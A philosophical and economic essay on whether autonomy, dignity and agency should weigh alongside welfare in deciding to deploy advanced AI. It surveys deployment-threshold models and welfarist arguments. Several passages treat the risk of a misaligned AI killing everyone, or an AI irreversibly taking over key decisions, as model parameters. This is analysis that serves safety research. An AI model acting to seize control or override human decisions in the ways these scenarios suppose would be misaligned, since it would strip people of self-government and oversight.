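# Autonomy, dignity and other non-welfare values in deciding whether to deploy advanced AI

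## What a deployment evaluation measures, and what autonomy, dignity and agency mean

A deployment evaluation assesses whether to put an AI system into use. For advanced systems, which can do most of the cognitive work that people now do, evaluators usually compare gains and losses in welfare, meaning how well a life goes for the person living it. The gains are longer lives and higher consumption, and the losses are deaths in a possible catastrophe. Critics want the comparison to include human autonomy, dignity and agency too, and some would include these even if they made nobody's life go better.

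Two imagined futures illustrate the disagreement. In the self-governed future, people choose their own work, partners and beliefs, elect governments that do roughly what voters asked for, and live with their mistakes. In the arranged future, a benevolent AI system settles these matters for them. It picks careers, introduces spouses, sets taxes and plans cities so skillfully that every person in the self-governed future has a counterpart in the arranged one whose life goes equally well. People disagree about whether the self-governed future is still better, and by how much. One way to measure the difference is by how many years of life it would be worth giving up to have the self-governed future.

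### How evaluators count welfare

The standard method is cost-benefit analysis. An analyst lists the effects of each option, assigns each effect a money value, multiplies that value by the effect's probability if it is uncertain, and recommends the option with the largest total. The money value is normally what people would pay to get or avoid the effect. If a diagnostic system would spare 10,000 patients a wait that each would pay $50 to avoid, the analyst counts that as a $500,000 benefit.

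Measuring welfare in money relies on a view of what welfare is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, economists came to identify welfare with the satisfaction of preferences because pleasure and pain are hard to measure and harder to compare between people. Preferences can be seen in people's choices and valued with the help of money. This view is a desire theory of welfare, which has two main rivals.

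Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. The best-known objection is the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person, for life, whatever experiences they most valued, such as writing a great novel, without their knowing that they were plugged in. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a mistake, because people want to do things and not only to have the experience of doing them. Desire theorists can agree, since someone who wants to write a novel does not get what they want by hallucinating that they wrote one. They have more difficulty with desires formed in unusual circumstances. A young man raised in a monastery might want to stay there because he has no idea what life as a cook or a gardener would be like, and it seems possible that he would be better off outside. Objective list theorists say that some things, such as knowledge and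 friendship, make a life go better in a way that neither pleasure nor desire fully accounts for. Critics find this élitist, though including autonomy on the list weakens the charge somewhat.

None of the three theories of welfare is generally accepted, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism after only a brief look at the experience machine thought experiment. In practice, evaluators use proxies for welfare. Health economists calculate quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, by multiplying each year of life by a weight for its quality, where 1 is full health and 0 is death. Ten years with an illness weighted at 0.7 therefore count as seven QALYs. Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site, describes QALYs as rough measures of a person's health that are often used as indicators of welfare. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) uses life-years and QALYs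 in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to ask when to launch a superintelligent system.

Measured welfare is whatever an evaluator manages to put into numbers, and it can fall well short of welfare. Two lives with equal QALYs may differ in friendship, in knowledge, or in how far the person runs their own affairs. Someone who objects that a QALY count misses autonomy may still think that only welfare matters, because they may consider autonomy part of welfare. Satisfaction surveys have a different weakness, which is that people living in deprivation tend to lower their expectations as a way of coping. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen documented this tendency, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) reports it among his reasons for rejecting utility as the measure of how people fare. Contented answers from people in the arranged future would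 be open to the same doubt.

To get from individual lives to a verdict on a whole future, an evaluator needs a social welfare function, a rule that ranks outcomes using only the welfare levels of individuals. The simplest one adds them up:

$$W = w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n$$

Suppose two people would have welfare levels of 5 and 5 in one outcome and 9 and 2 in another. Adding their welfare ranks the second outcome higher, 11 to 10, while comparing only the worst-off person's welfare ranks the first higher, 5 to 2. But any rule that uses only welfare must rank two outcomes equally if every individual has the same welfare in both, whatever else is true of them. The self-governed and arranged futures therefore tie. Welfarism is the view that this tie is correct because only welfare makes outcomes better or worse. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2004) allow non-welfare information to vary between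 cases and prove a version of the theorem that derives welfarist rankings from a set of axioms. A social value function can break the tie because it ranks outcomes using welfare and at least one non-welfare value, meaning something that makes an outcome better or an act right apart from its effect on anyone's welfare.

### Autonomy and its neighbours

Personal autonomy is a person's capacity and real opportunity to run their own life by their own reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), accounts of this capacity commonly require competence, which includes rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, which means that the desires a person acts on are in some sense their own. On this view, freedom concerns whether people can act on their desires, while autonomy concerns where those desires come from. A shopping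 assistant that offers thousands more products gives its user more options, but it makes the user less autonomous if it also cultivates the wants it serves. Nor does governing oneself guarantee a wider range of options, according to the encyclopedia's *Personal Autonomy* (2002).

A "real opportunity" requires more than formal permission. A citizen who has the right to vote but has no car and lives 200 kilometres from the polling station is permitted to vote but has no real opportunity to do so.

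Autonomy also has a basic and an ideal form. Basic autonomy is a minimal status that most adults have: they are responsible for what they do and can speak for themselves. Ideal autonomy means being maximally authentic and free of manipulation, which perhaps nobody fully achieves. To weigh autonomy against welfare, an evaluator needs a version that comes in degrees, while a rule against overriding people's decisions fits better with a threshold that nearly everyone meets.

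Collective self-government is a people's, or humanity's, power to decide its own course. People could lose it while keeping most of their personal autonomy, for example if an AI system wrote the criminal code, set interest rates and negotiated treaties without any vote, but otherwise left them to choose their jobs, faiths and friends without manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a similar, older case from political theory. An empire governs a colony at its own discretion but rarely interferes. The colony revolts, and its new government passes more laws than the empire ever did. Many people still judge that the nation has gained political liberty.

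Non-domination means not being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere. A slave whose kindly master leaves him alone is still dominated, because the master could interfere at any time. A self-governing people can also dominate some of its own members. Suppose that voters repeatedly and freely authorise a policing AI to search the homes of one minority, with no warrant and no appeal. The people as a whole is deciding its own course, but the minority is dominated even in a year with no searches. Theorists disagree about what makes power unchecked. Some ask whether effective and publicly known rules control it, others whether the people affected control it themselves. In an example from the republican philosopher Philip Pettit, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Andrea's instructions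 control Bob's power, so he does not dominate her. An AI assistant that blocks its user's gambling account on the same terms would not dominate the user either.

Until about the middle of the nineteenth century, "dignity" mostly meant rank, and it can still mean composure or integrity. The sense relevant to AI is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity* calls human dignity, an unearned status that all people share equally. Under Immanuel Kant's formula, this status requires others to treat a person always as an end and never merely as a means. A policy can violate dignity even when nobody dominates anybody. For example, a health service might use an AI system to rank patients for kidney transplants by how much tax each will pay later in life. The rule could be public, courts could hear appeals, and patients could join other voters in repealing it. Nobody would hold unchecked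 power over the patients, but the service would still treat them as sources of revenue.

Agency is the ability to act and make a difference to what happens. A chemist might work beside an AI system that consults her, explains its reasoning and never acts on her without consent, but that reaches every result a week before she could. Her dignity is intact, but nothing she does changes what is discovered in chemistry. A person can also have more agency than autonomy. For example, a campaigner with a staff of AI systems may get a law changed for a cause she supports only because a news feed manipulated her.

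The most influential account of agency is Sen's. His 1984 lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, treat well-being and agency as two perspectives on a person, neither of which can be reduced to the other. Alkire (2008), in *Concepts and Measures of Agency*, illustrates why with someone who volunteers late into the evening at a homeless shelter, which advances a goal of their own but leaves them tired and anxious. Sen's concept is narrower than the ability to make a difference, because it covers only goals that people value and have reason to value.

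Sen also distinguishes control, which people have when they make the choices and carry out the procedures themselves, from effective power, which they have when things go as they would have chosen and because they would have chosen it. If the AI system in the arranged future arranges people's lives according to what they would have chosen, they lose control but keep effective power in Sen's sense. If it follows its own idea of what is good for them, they lose both, even though an observer might see the same careers and marriages. Objections to the arranged future ought to be stronger in the second case, but a description that mentions only benevolence doesn't specify which case is meant.

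### Three ways autonomy can matter

Autonomy can matter as a means to welfare, because people often know their own circumstances better than officials or those running a program do, and those who choose for themselves can notice a bad choice and reverse it. It can matter as a part of welfare, "one of the elements of well-being" in John Stuart Mill's phrase, so that running one's own life is part of what makes it go well. It can also matter independently of welfare, so that losing it is bad, or taking it away is wrong, even if no one is worse off.

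Comparing the two futures tests whether autonomy has value independent of welfare, because both contain the same total welfare. The total for the self-governed future already includes whatever welfare people gain by choosing for themselves, and the arranged future reaches the same total by other means. If autonomy is part of welfare, the arranged future must contain more of something else, perhaps pleasure, to make up for the missing autonomy. Anyone who fully takes this into account and still ranks the self-governed future higher thinks autonomy has value beyond its contribution to welfare.

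It is hard to know how people have understood the test, because which futures count as equal in welfare depends on the theory of welfare. Suppose the self-governed future and the arranged future each contain 7 units of pleasure per person (the numbers are only illustrative). For a hedonist the two are equal in welfare, so a hedonist who prefers the self-governed future has accepted a non-welfare value. A list theorist who counts the autonomy in the self-governed future as worth 3 more units would put the welfare totals at 10 and 7. For this person, preferring the self-governed future is ordinary welfarism, and the arranged future would need 10 units of pleasure for the test to apply. A list theorist who thought that no amount of pleasure could replace autonomy could not construct an equal pair at all.

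On a desire theory, the inhabitants' welfare depends on what they want. If they want to run their own lives, the arranged future frustrates that desire even if they never find out, and it has to compensate them. If the AI system has brought them up never to want this, there is no frustrated desire to compensate for. The arranged future can then equal the alternative in welfare just because the system shaped their desires, which is suspicious. Appealing to the desires people would have if fully informed offers limited help, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that even an informed-desire theorist should hold that satisfying a desire benefits people only if they actually have it. Anyone who objects to equality reached this way must then either give up the desire theory or admit that something besides welfare is at stake.

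Doubt about the stipulations can also spoil the test. A reader who suspects that the AI system will not stay benevolent is reacting to a risk to welfare, and that reaction is not evidence of value independent of welfare. The test also compares only outcomes, and a person may rate the two futures equal yet still think it wrong to impose the arranged one on people who govern themselves.

### The deployment threshold

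These questions matter in practice because they can affect the deployment threshold, which is the highest probability of catastrophe at which an evaluator still judges deploying better than not deploying. An evaluator with a threshold of 2% would deploy at a risk of 1% and refuse at 3%. The threshold depends on how good a successful deployment would be, how bad the catastrophe would be, and how good life would be without the system. Counting autonomy for its own sake can change all three, and it need not lower the threshold. It makes success less valuable, and so justifies less risk, if success means something like the arranged future, but it makes success more valuable if people would gain control over their lives that they now lack because of illness or poverty. A catastrophe that kills everyone would also end autonomy as well as welfare.

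There are four positions in this debate. The first is that only welfare should count, so autonomy matters only insofar as it affects welfare. The second is that autonomy is part of welfare, so an evaluation that omits autonomy mismeasures welfare. The third is that autonomy is a separate value that can be traded off against welfare. The fourth is that autonomy and dignity limit what anyone may deploy, and that these limits cannot be overridden simply because the benefits are larger.

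## The view that only welfare should count

### The case for welfarism

Welfarists usually want to protect people's autonomy, but only because people who run their own affairs tend to live better lives.

Suppose an AI system could choose cancer treatments better than patients and their doctors do, and would save 1,000 lives a year. A health ministry keeps it out of hospitals so that patients can go on making the choice themselves, and the bereaved families ask why. The ministry might answer that patients would feel lost without the choice, or that making it is part of a good life. Those are benefits to patients, so an evaluator can weigh them against the deaths, as welfarists recommend. But if the ministry concedes that patients would be no worse off in any way without the choice, and insists that the choice still matters, then 1,000 people a year die for something that benefits nobody. Welfarists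 think this is very hard to justify to the people harmed, especially when they never agreed to accept the harm.

Critics reply that some acts are wrong even though they leave nobody worse off. Someone who secretly reads a friend's diary, tells no one and never treats the friend any differently still seems to have wronged her. Welfarists answer that people who read diaries usually get caught or use what they learned, so it is useful to have a strong aversion to diary-reading that persists even when the reader feels safe. They explain the appeal of the self-governed future in the same way. Those who have offered to run other people's lives have often been ignorant or self-interested, so people distrust such offers even when asked to imagine an AI system that never errs.

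If this explanation is right, we would expect people to guard most closely the decisions that outsiders would make worst, and that seems roughly true. Few passengers resent having no say in how the pilot lands the plane, but most people would resent a stranger choosing their spouse, and the stranger would probably choose badly. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because someone who values autonomy for its own sake can also explain it, by saying that marriage is more central to running one's own life than a plane landing is. Explaining an intuition by its usefulness also weakens the case for a non-welfare value without showing that there is no such value. Evolution can explain why people are attached to pleasure and survival, and welfarists don't conclude that these are worthless in themselves.

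Welfarists also argue that a single scale keeps decisions consistent. Suppose a government gives up 10 QALYs for each unit of autonomy it protects in hospitals, however it measures the units, but refuses to give up 2 QALYs to protect a unit in care homes. If it protected one unit less in hospitals and one more in care homes, it would have the same amount of autonomy and 8 more QALYs. Putting everything on one scale avoids this kind of waste and lets outsiders check officials' calculations. If officials can instead invoke dignity whenever they dislike the result, they can defend almost any decision.

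This is a good argument for having an explicit exchange rate between autonomy and welfare. It does not show that the rate should be zero, because a government that always sacrificed up to 5 QALYs per unit of autonomy would be just as consistent. To show that it should be, welfarists need a further premise, such as that any other rule will sometimes pick an outcome that is worse for everyone.

### Life-years for people already alive

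Bostrom builds his deployment models on a narrow kind of welfarism. He takes what he calls a person-affecting perspective, which counts the interests of people who already exist but not those of anyone born later. In the simplest model, all that matters is how long these people live and how good each year is.

Suppose that a person has the same probability $m$ of dying every year. Their life expectancy is then $1/m$, so someone with a 2.5% chance of dying each year can expect 40 more years. If each year has quality $q$, they can expect $q/m$ QALYs. Let $m_0$ and $q_0$ describe life without superintelligence, let $m_1$ and $q_1$ describe life after a successful launch, and let $x$ be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Never launching gives $q_0/m_0$ QALYs per person, and launching now gives $(1-x)q_1/m_1$. Launching is better when

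$$(1-x)\frac{q_1}{m_1} > \frac{q_0}{m_0}, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad x < 1-\frac{q_0 m_1}{q_1 m_0}$$

The right-hand side of the last inequality is the deployment threshold. Bostrom puts average remaining life at 40 years, which is about the world's life expectancy minus its median age. He assumes that a superintelligent system would develop medicine that keeps everyone's mortality at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate, roughly 0.07% a year, gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the quality of life stays the same, the threshold is $1 - 40/1400$, or 97%. If AI medicine raises average remaining life only from 40 to 60 years, the threshold is $1 - 40/60$, or 33%. Doubling the quality of life as well would raise it to 67%.

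The 97% figure is so high because the prize is 35 times as large as the stake. Bostrom rejects the comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette goes on living, while everyone now alive will die fairly soon without radically better medicine. He compares it instead to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition.

Bostrom notes that $x$ can also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. Suppose a launch is certain to kill 96% of people and give the other 4% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be 56 years, compared with 40 without the launch, so the launch passes. Many people who would accept a 96% risk of death for a dying patient would be horrified by this. A welfarist can rule it out by giving more weight to those who end up worst off, but then average life expectancy is no longer the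 right measure.

### How long to wait

In practice the choice is rarely between launching now and never launching. Safety researchers can use a delay to lower the risk, while people go on dying of ordinary causes. Bostrom's timing model assumes that the risk of catastrophe starts at $p_0$ and declines at a steady rate $r$. Maximising expected life-years then means launching once the risk has fallen to

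$$p^* = \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

When the risk has fallen to $p^*$, another month of safety work would save as many life-years as would be lost to ordinary deaths in that month. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year ($r \approx 0.105$), $p^*$ is 18.6%, so it is best to wait about eight months.

If the initial risk is 50%, the same rate of progress makes it worth waiting nine years. If the risk fell by only 1% of its current level each year, it would be best to launch immediately, because too many people would die while the risk slowly fell. If it fell by 90% a year, the best wait would be under two years, because researchers would quickly remove most of the risk. The longest waits come from intermediate rates of progress combined with a very high initial risk.

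Three adjustments change these figures:

- **Discounting.** A discount rate makes a year of life count for less the further off it is. At 3% a year, the eight-month wait in the first example becomes 2.6 years, since discounting shrinks the centuries that a successful launch would add. But if life after the launch is also twice as good, it is best to launch at once. Without discounting, twice-as-good life would still have left a wait of about six months, so here impatience speeds up the launch, which is the reverse of its usual effect.
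- **Risk aversion.** Few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining years or die on the spot. Bostrom allows for this by making each additional QALY worth less than the one before, at a rate he takes from studies in health economics. Waits get longer, but not dramatically. In the now-or-never choice, the same adjustment lowers the 97% threshold only to about 93%.
- **Priority to the worse off.** People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch, and many of them cannot wait for a safer one. Giving their interests extra weight therefore favours launching earlier.

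The last of these depends on who counts as worse off. On one view, a person who reaches 70 has had a full life and gains little from further years. The young would then have the stronger claim, and the best launch date would be significantly later. Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now tend to come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

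He also expects safety to improve fastest in the first months after developers have a system ready to launch, because they can then test that system instead of guessing from weaker ones. In many of his scenarios it is best to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He doesn't recommend this as policy, partly because real pauses can go wrong. For example, he says a government might build a powerful control apparatus to enforce a pause and push the world in a totalitarian direction.

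The waits are short partly because the model assumes a constant 2.5% annual chance of death. This gives the right life expectancy but the wrong timing of deaths, because most people die old. At 2.5%, about 200 million people would die each year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population, so the model overstates the deaths during a short delay roughly threefold. With the actual death rate, the best wait in the first example is around a decade instead of eight months. The 97% threshold doesn't change, because it depends only on life expectancy.

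### Growth against extinction

Economists have mostly asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. Extra consumption is worth less to people the richer they are, and a curvature parameter, $\theta$, measures how quickly its value falls. At $\theta = 1$, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, while at $\theta = 2$, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Whenever $\theta$ is above 1, there is a ceiling on how much welfare consumption can bring.

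Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, summarizes his 2024 model, in which AI raises growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. In another version, a planner chooses how long to run an AI system that carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and the answer depends heavily on the curvature of the utility function.

A worked example shows why. Suppose that the system raises consumption by 10% a year, with a 1% risk of extinction each year, and that the planner can switch it off at any time and keep the gains. Suppose also that a year of life is now worth six times what a person consumes in a year. Running the system for another year gains 10% of consumption and loses 1% of the value of life, so the planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If $c$ is consumption as a multiple of today's, the value of a year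 of life relative to consumption is

$$6 + \ln c \quad \text{at } \theta = 1, \qquad\qquad 7c - 1 \quad \text{at } \theta = 2$$

At $\theta = 1$, the ratio reaches ten only when people are 55 times richer. That takes 40 years, and the cumulative risk of extinction by then is 33%. At $\theta = 2$, it reaches ten when people are 57% richer, which takes four and a half years and carries a cumulative risk of about 4%. The ratio reaches ten sooner with higher curvature because further growth soon adds little to people's welfare, while extinction would still take their lives.

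The result changes if AI also makes people live longer. Relatively large risks can then be worth taking, which Jones calls a surprising finding of his earlier model. A person who already has plenty to spend may care much more about another fifty healthy years than about more money. This brings his conclusions closer to those of the life-year models.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, leave longer lives out and get much lower thresholds. They compare a world in which humans stay in charge and the economy grows at 1.75% a year with one in which an AI system takes over the main decisions and the economy grows far faster. Write $W_0$ for total discounted welfare in the first world and $W_A$ for its counterpart in the second if the takeover goes well. If there is a probability $p$ that the AI system is misaligned and kills everyone at once, the takeover is worth the risk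 when

$$(1-p)W_A > W_0, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p < 1-\frac{W_0}{W_A}$$

They also calculate how late extinction would have to come, if it were certain eventually, for the faster growth to be worthwhile. These are their results with a 3% discount rate and 30% growth after the takeover.

| Curvature ($\theta$) | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction |
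|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 42 years after takeover |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years after takeover |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years after takeover |

The paper's text misprints the 0.28% as 0.0028%. At $\theta = 0.7$ the welfare from 30% growth is infinite, so any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable. Growiec and Prettner prefer values of $\theta$ above 1, which most estimates of individual risk aversion support, and they conclude that the world is spending far too little on AI safety. They also warn that a few political leaders and company heads who are unusually willing to take risks may make the decision.

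The 196-year figure is the 0.28% figure in another form, not a sign of concern for distant descendants. At a 3% discount rate, welfare more than 196 years from now makes up about 0.28% of total welfare, so losing it for certain is about as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything today.

Curvature only partly explains why these thresholds are so low. The model measures consumption as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to survive, and the published results fit a starting level of about 47,000 times that minimum. At $\theta = 1.5$, people that rich already have more than 99% of the welfare that consumption could ever give them, so AI can add almost nothing. If people started at 50 times the minimum instead, the same calculation would give a threshold of about 9% at $\theta = 1.5$ and 1% at $\theta = 2$. Both are still cautious, but the first is thirty times higher than the published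 threshold.

Models that count only welfare give thresholds ranging from 97% to 0.001%. They differ because Bostrom assumes that AI could give people time, which they badly lack, while Growiec and Prettner assume that it would give them more of something they already have in abundance. Autonomy plays no part in this disagreement. A welfarist can defend a low threshold by arguing that radical life extension is unlikely or that people would value it less than its length suggests.

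The best outcome in Growiec and Prettner's model is also close to the arranged future. A benevolent AI system takes over the key decisions, they expect the takeover to be irreversible, and consumption soars. They say this is always strictly better than no takeover because it brings faster growth with no additional drawbacks or risk. They count loss of agency and purpose among the side effects of growth that could build up until humanity is permanently disempowered. In their model, this loss can make a catastrophe more likely, but it doesn't make a successful outcome any less good.

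### Paying for a lower risk

Accepting a high risk when deploying advanced AI is compatible with spending a great deal on safety. Similarly, a patient who would accept a 30% chance of dying in surgery should still pay for a better surgeon to reduce that risk.

According to Jones, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley conclude that standard cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending to reduce existential risk even if it places no weight on future generations. They argue that people who want governments to spend more on preventing catastrophes therefore don't need to appeal, as many do, to the trillions of people who might live in the far future.

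His own estimate shows how. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. How much of this to spend depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's model, the ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the product of three numbers:

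$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \text{effectiveness} \times \text{risk} \times \text{value of life}$$

Here $s$ is the share of GDP spent on safety. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. With cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life, the ratio is 1.8%, so people should spend almost 2% of GDP on reducing the risk.

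In the full model, Jones assumes that spending could remove at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade. When he varies the assumptions at random, the average is above 8%, and in most cases at least 1% is justified. Spending isn't worthwhile if the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. The effectiveness of spending is the weakest part of the estimate, because nobody has good data on how much a billion dollars of safety research lowers the risk of extinction. The value of life is better established, since governments already use it to decide how much to spend on safer roads.

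### Whose welfare counts

Advocates of delaying AI often appeal to the far future. They argue that extinction would destroy almost everything of value that could ever exist, whereas a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of it. On this view, even a small reduction in extinction risk would justify a long delay.

Some utilitarians object that this argument works for an asteroid but not obviously for AI. An asteroid could leave no civilisation behind, but AI systems that replaced humanity might build their own. If those systems were conscious, or had preferences that matter morally, their civilisation might contain as much welfare as a human one. Someone who counts welfare impartially cannot prefer the human civilisation just because its members are human. So advocates of delay who treat replacement by AI like an asteroid strike seem to rely on an unstated preference for human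 survival or control.

On this argument, human extinction would still be terrible for those who died in it. But once the far future no longer decides the question, the interests of people now alive matter more, and they may favour deploying AI sooner. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people, or 7.5% of everyone alive, would die of ordinary causes during a ten-year pause. If the pause halved a 2% risk of extinction, it would improve each person's chances of survival by only one percentage point. On these numbers, the pause would lead to more deaths than it prevented, provided that AI would otherwise have prevented most of the ordinary deaths.

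People who favour delay reply that the numbers are wrong. A pause that lowered the risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points a year would save more existing people than would die because of it, and someone who starts from a 20% risk may well expect a reduction that large. They also reply that nobody knows whether AI systems will have any welfare at all, so it is reckless to assume that their civilisation would be as good as a human one. Defenders of the argument answer that an AI civilisation could also turn out better. That may be true, but people know that human lives can go well, and nobody has comparable evidence about AI systems.

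A third reply accepts the charge. Some people say they value the continuation of human civilisation, expect their grandchildren to share far more of their values than an AI system would, and see no reason to apologise for this. They may be right, but anyone who prefers the human future even if an AI future would contain just as much welfare is relying on a non-welfare value.

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) starts from much the same premise but treats it as a reason to reject total utilitarianism, which aims for the largest possible sum of wellbeing across all sentient beings. If AI systems could feel far more pleasure than humans per unit of energy, maximising the total would mean giving them nearly all resources, even if humans went without. Philosophers have long used an imaginary creature of this kind, the utility monster, as an objection to utilitarianism, and the essay warns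 that AI could make it real.

The essay discusses a compromise from a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, under which such AI systems would receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. A utilitarian would give up almost nothing, since total welfare would hardly change, and humans might live very well on their share. AI Frontiers objects that nobody can control the future precisely enough to guarantee such a split. If people had to choose between securing human survival and keeping open the chance of enormous AI welfare, a consistent total utilitarian might risk human survival for that chance. In one of the essay's scenarios, the public votes to keep humans in control of society, but utilitarians who think AI systems would govern better release one anyway.

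This seems correct as a point about total utilitarianism, assuming that AI systems are sentient, that they get much more welfare than humans from the same resources, and that humans and AI systems cannot both flourish. There is less evidence for it as a claim about the people who build AI. The essay reports an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior. This is one person's guess, and the essay acknowledges that possibly none of the influential people it names endorse extinction.

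Welfarists can also avoid the conclusion by being less impartial about whose welfare they count. In Bostrom's person-affecting model, a launch that kills everyone alive is a total loss, even if blissful AI systems survive it. But the model also gives no weight to anyone's future grandchildren. An AI Frontiers essay favours Eigenism, the view that people should care about others' wellbeing in proportion to how closely connected they are to them. The essay argues against impartiality, but a person could accept all of it and still hold that only welfare matters.

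### What people want besides longer lives

The most common complaint about Bostrom's calculation is that counting QALYs leaves out much of what people care about. People want their children to have happy lives, and they may also want humanity to continue after them or to live in a world they understand. Haggstrom makes this complaint in *Full speed ahead!*. He points out that, under the model, launching immediately is sometimes the best choice even at a 95% risk of catastrophe, and he doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk in exchange for living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, but it seems very unlikely that most people would accept a 95% risk.

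Bostrom thinks that people's concern for one another roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while the young may want an earlier one for the sake of their grandparents. This covers only concern for people who are already alive, so his calculation leaves out any wish for humanity to continue after them.

In discussion of the paper, he agreed that people have such preferences. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting perspective as the whole truth, but that it might be one part of a more plausible and complex view, so it is worth finding out what it implies. He thought AI could help people who want to live in a world they understand, by explaining things better and perhaps by enhancing their minds. Most people already cannot explain how their phones work, and nobody fully understands the basic laws of physics.

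The first part of this answer is fair, since philosophers often work out the consequences of a view that they only partly accept. But it means that 97% is the threshold for one component, and someone who also gives weight to other components needs a different number. The answer about understanding is less convincing. A person who cannot explain how a phone works may still understand how their town makes decisions and whom to complain to about a bad one. An AI system could explain its decisions to them very clearly without giving them any say.

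Haggstrom also objects that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches a superintelligent system. In the surgery comparison, the patient decides whether to operate. Bostrom replied in the discussion that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a choice, whoever ought to make it.

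A welfarist who holds a desire theory can accept most of these complaints by treating them as faults in the QALY count and correcting it. The size of the correction depends on how much extra life people would give up to satisfy the desires behind the complaints, and the life-year model contains no estimate of that.

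## The view that autonomy counts as part of welfare

Suppose a hospital lets one patient choose her own treatment and chooses for another without asking him, and both live equally long in equal health. Many welfarists think the patient who chose was better off, at least in one respect. If a count of quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) misses this difference, they would improve the account of welfare rather than add a value outside it.

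### Two routes from autonomy to welfare

A desire theorist can say that autonomy matters because people want it. Someone who would rather manage her own money and make her own mistakes loses something if an AI system manages it for her, even if the system earns her more. On this view, how much autonomy is worth to each person depends on how much they want it, so a man who hates paperwork may lose nothing by handing over his accounts.

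But as Wall points out in *Autonomy and Options*, most people never set out to be autonomous. They become autonomous through the way they pursue other things. If people rarely think about autonomy as such, their desires may be a poor guide to how much it benefits them. Wall therefore assumes that autonomy is an objective good, meaning that it makes a person's life better in one respect even if she doesn't value it, though valuing it can add to the benefit.

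Hooker's *The Elements of Well-Being* lists autonomy alongside pleasure, friendship, significant achievement and important knowledge. On his definition, a person has autonomy to the extent that she has a variety of important options, her choices reflect her own value judgements, and she has thought about those judgements at least once. He asks readers to imagine two lives as alike as possible except that one contains more autonomy, and he thinks that life is better for the person living it. A sceptic might reply that the extra autonomy must have brought extra pleasure or achievement, but Hooker answers that people who choose for themselves also ruin friendships and miss opportunities, so the gains and losses can cancel out.

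Even so, readers may prefer the autonomous life for another reason. Wall mentions the idea that autonomy is an excellence, which could make a life more valuable without making it better for the person who lives it. Someone might admire an independent hermit and still doubt that his independence benefited him. Hooker's question is about benefit, and it isn't clear that readers can answer it without being influenced by their admiration.

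The two routes lead to different conclusions about contented people who have what Sen calls effective power but no control. Wall's example is someone with almost no options who still gets the life she would have chosen. On a desire theory, nothing is missing unless she also wants to do the choosing. Wall thinks she still isn't living fully on her own terms.

### What people would pay

If autonomy matters because people want it, evaluators need to know how much people want it. Posner and Sunstein (2017), in *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, propose a way to measure moral values in general. US agencies must list the costs and benefits of major regulations, but they often leave out moral values because they don't know how to price them. Posner and Sunstein argue that people can lose welfare when others violate their moral commitments, and that agencies should measure this loss by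 what people would pay to prevent the violation.

One of their examples is a 2012 rule to reduce rape in prisons. The Department of Justice drew on a survey that had asked people in one region of the country what they would pay to prevent a rape. The answers came to about $310,000 per adult victim. The respondents were not prisoners and probably had victims outside prison in mind, and Posner and Sunstein don't trust the exact figure. They still think the department was right to count the concern of people outside, on top of the harm to prisoners. (Sunstein headed the federal office that reviews such rules when the department issued this one.)

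An agency could use the same method for autonomy. Suppose a city wants to replace its elected school board with an AI system. If 100,000 households would each pay $30 a year to keep the board, the agency would count $3 million a year as a cost of replacing it.

One problem with this is that rich people will pay more than poor people for the same thing, because they miss the money less. Posner and Sunstein think this is often acceptable when people pay for their own safety. A poor family may reasonably prefer school supplies to a slightly lower risk of death, and a regulator who makes them buy the safety doesn't help them. They concede that shared goods are more complicated. Self-government is especially difficult, because it is partly meant to give everyone an equal say. In the school board survey, a household with ten times the income might count for ten times as much in deciding whether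 everybody keeps an equal vote.

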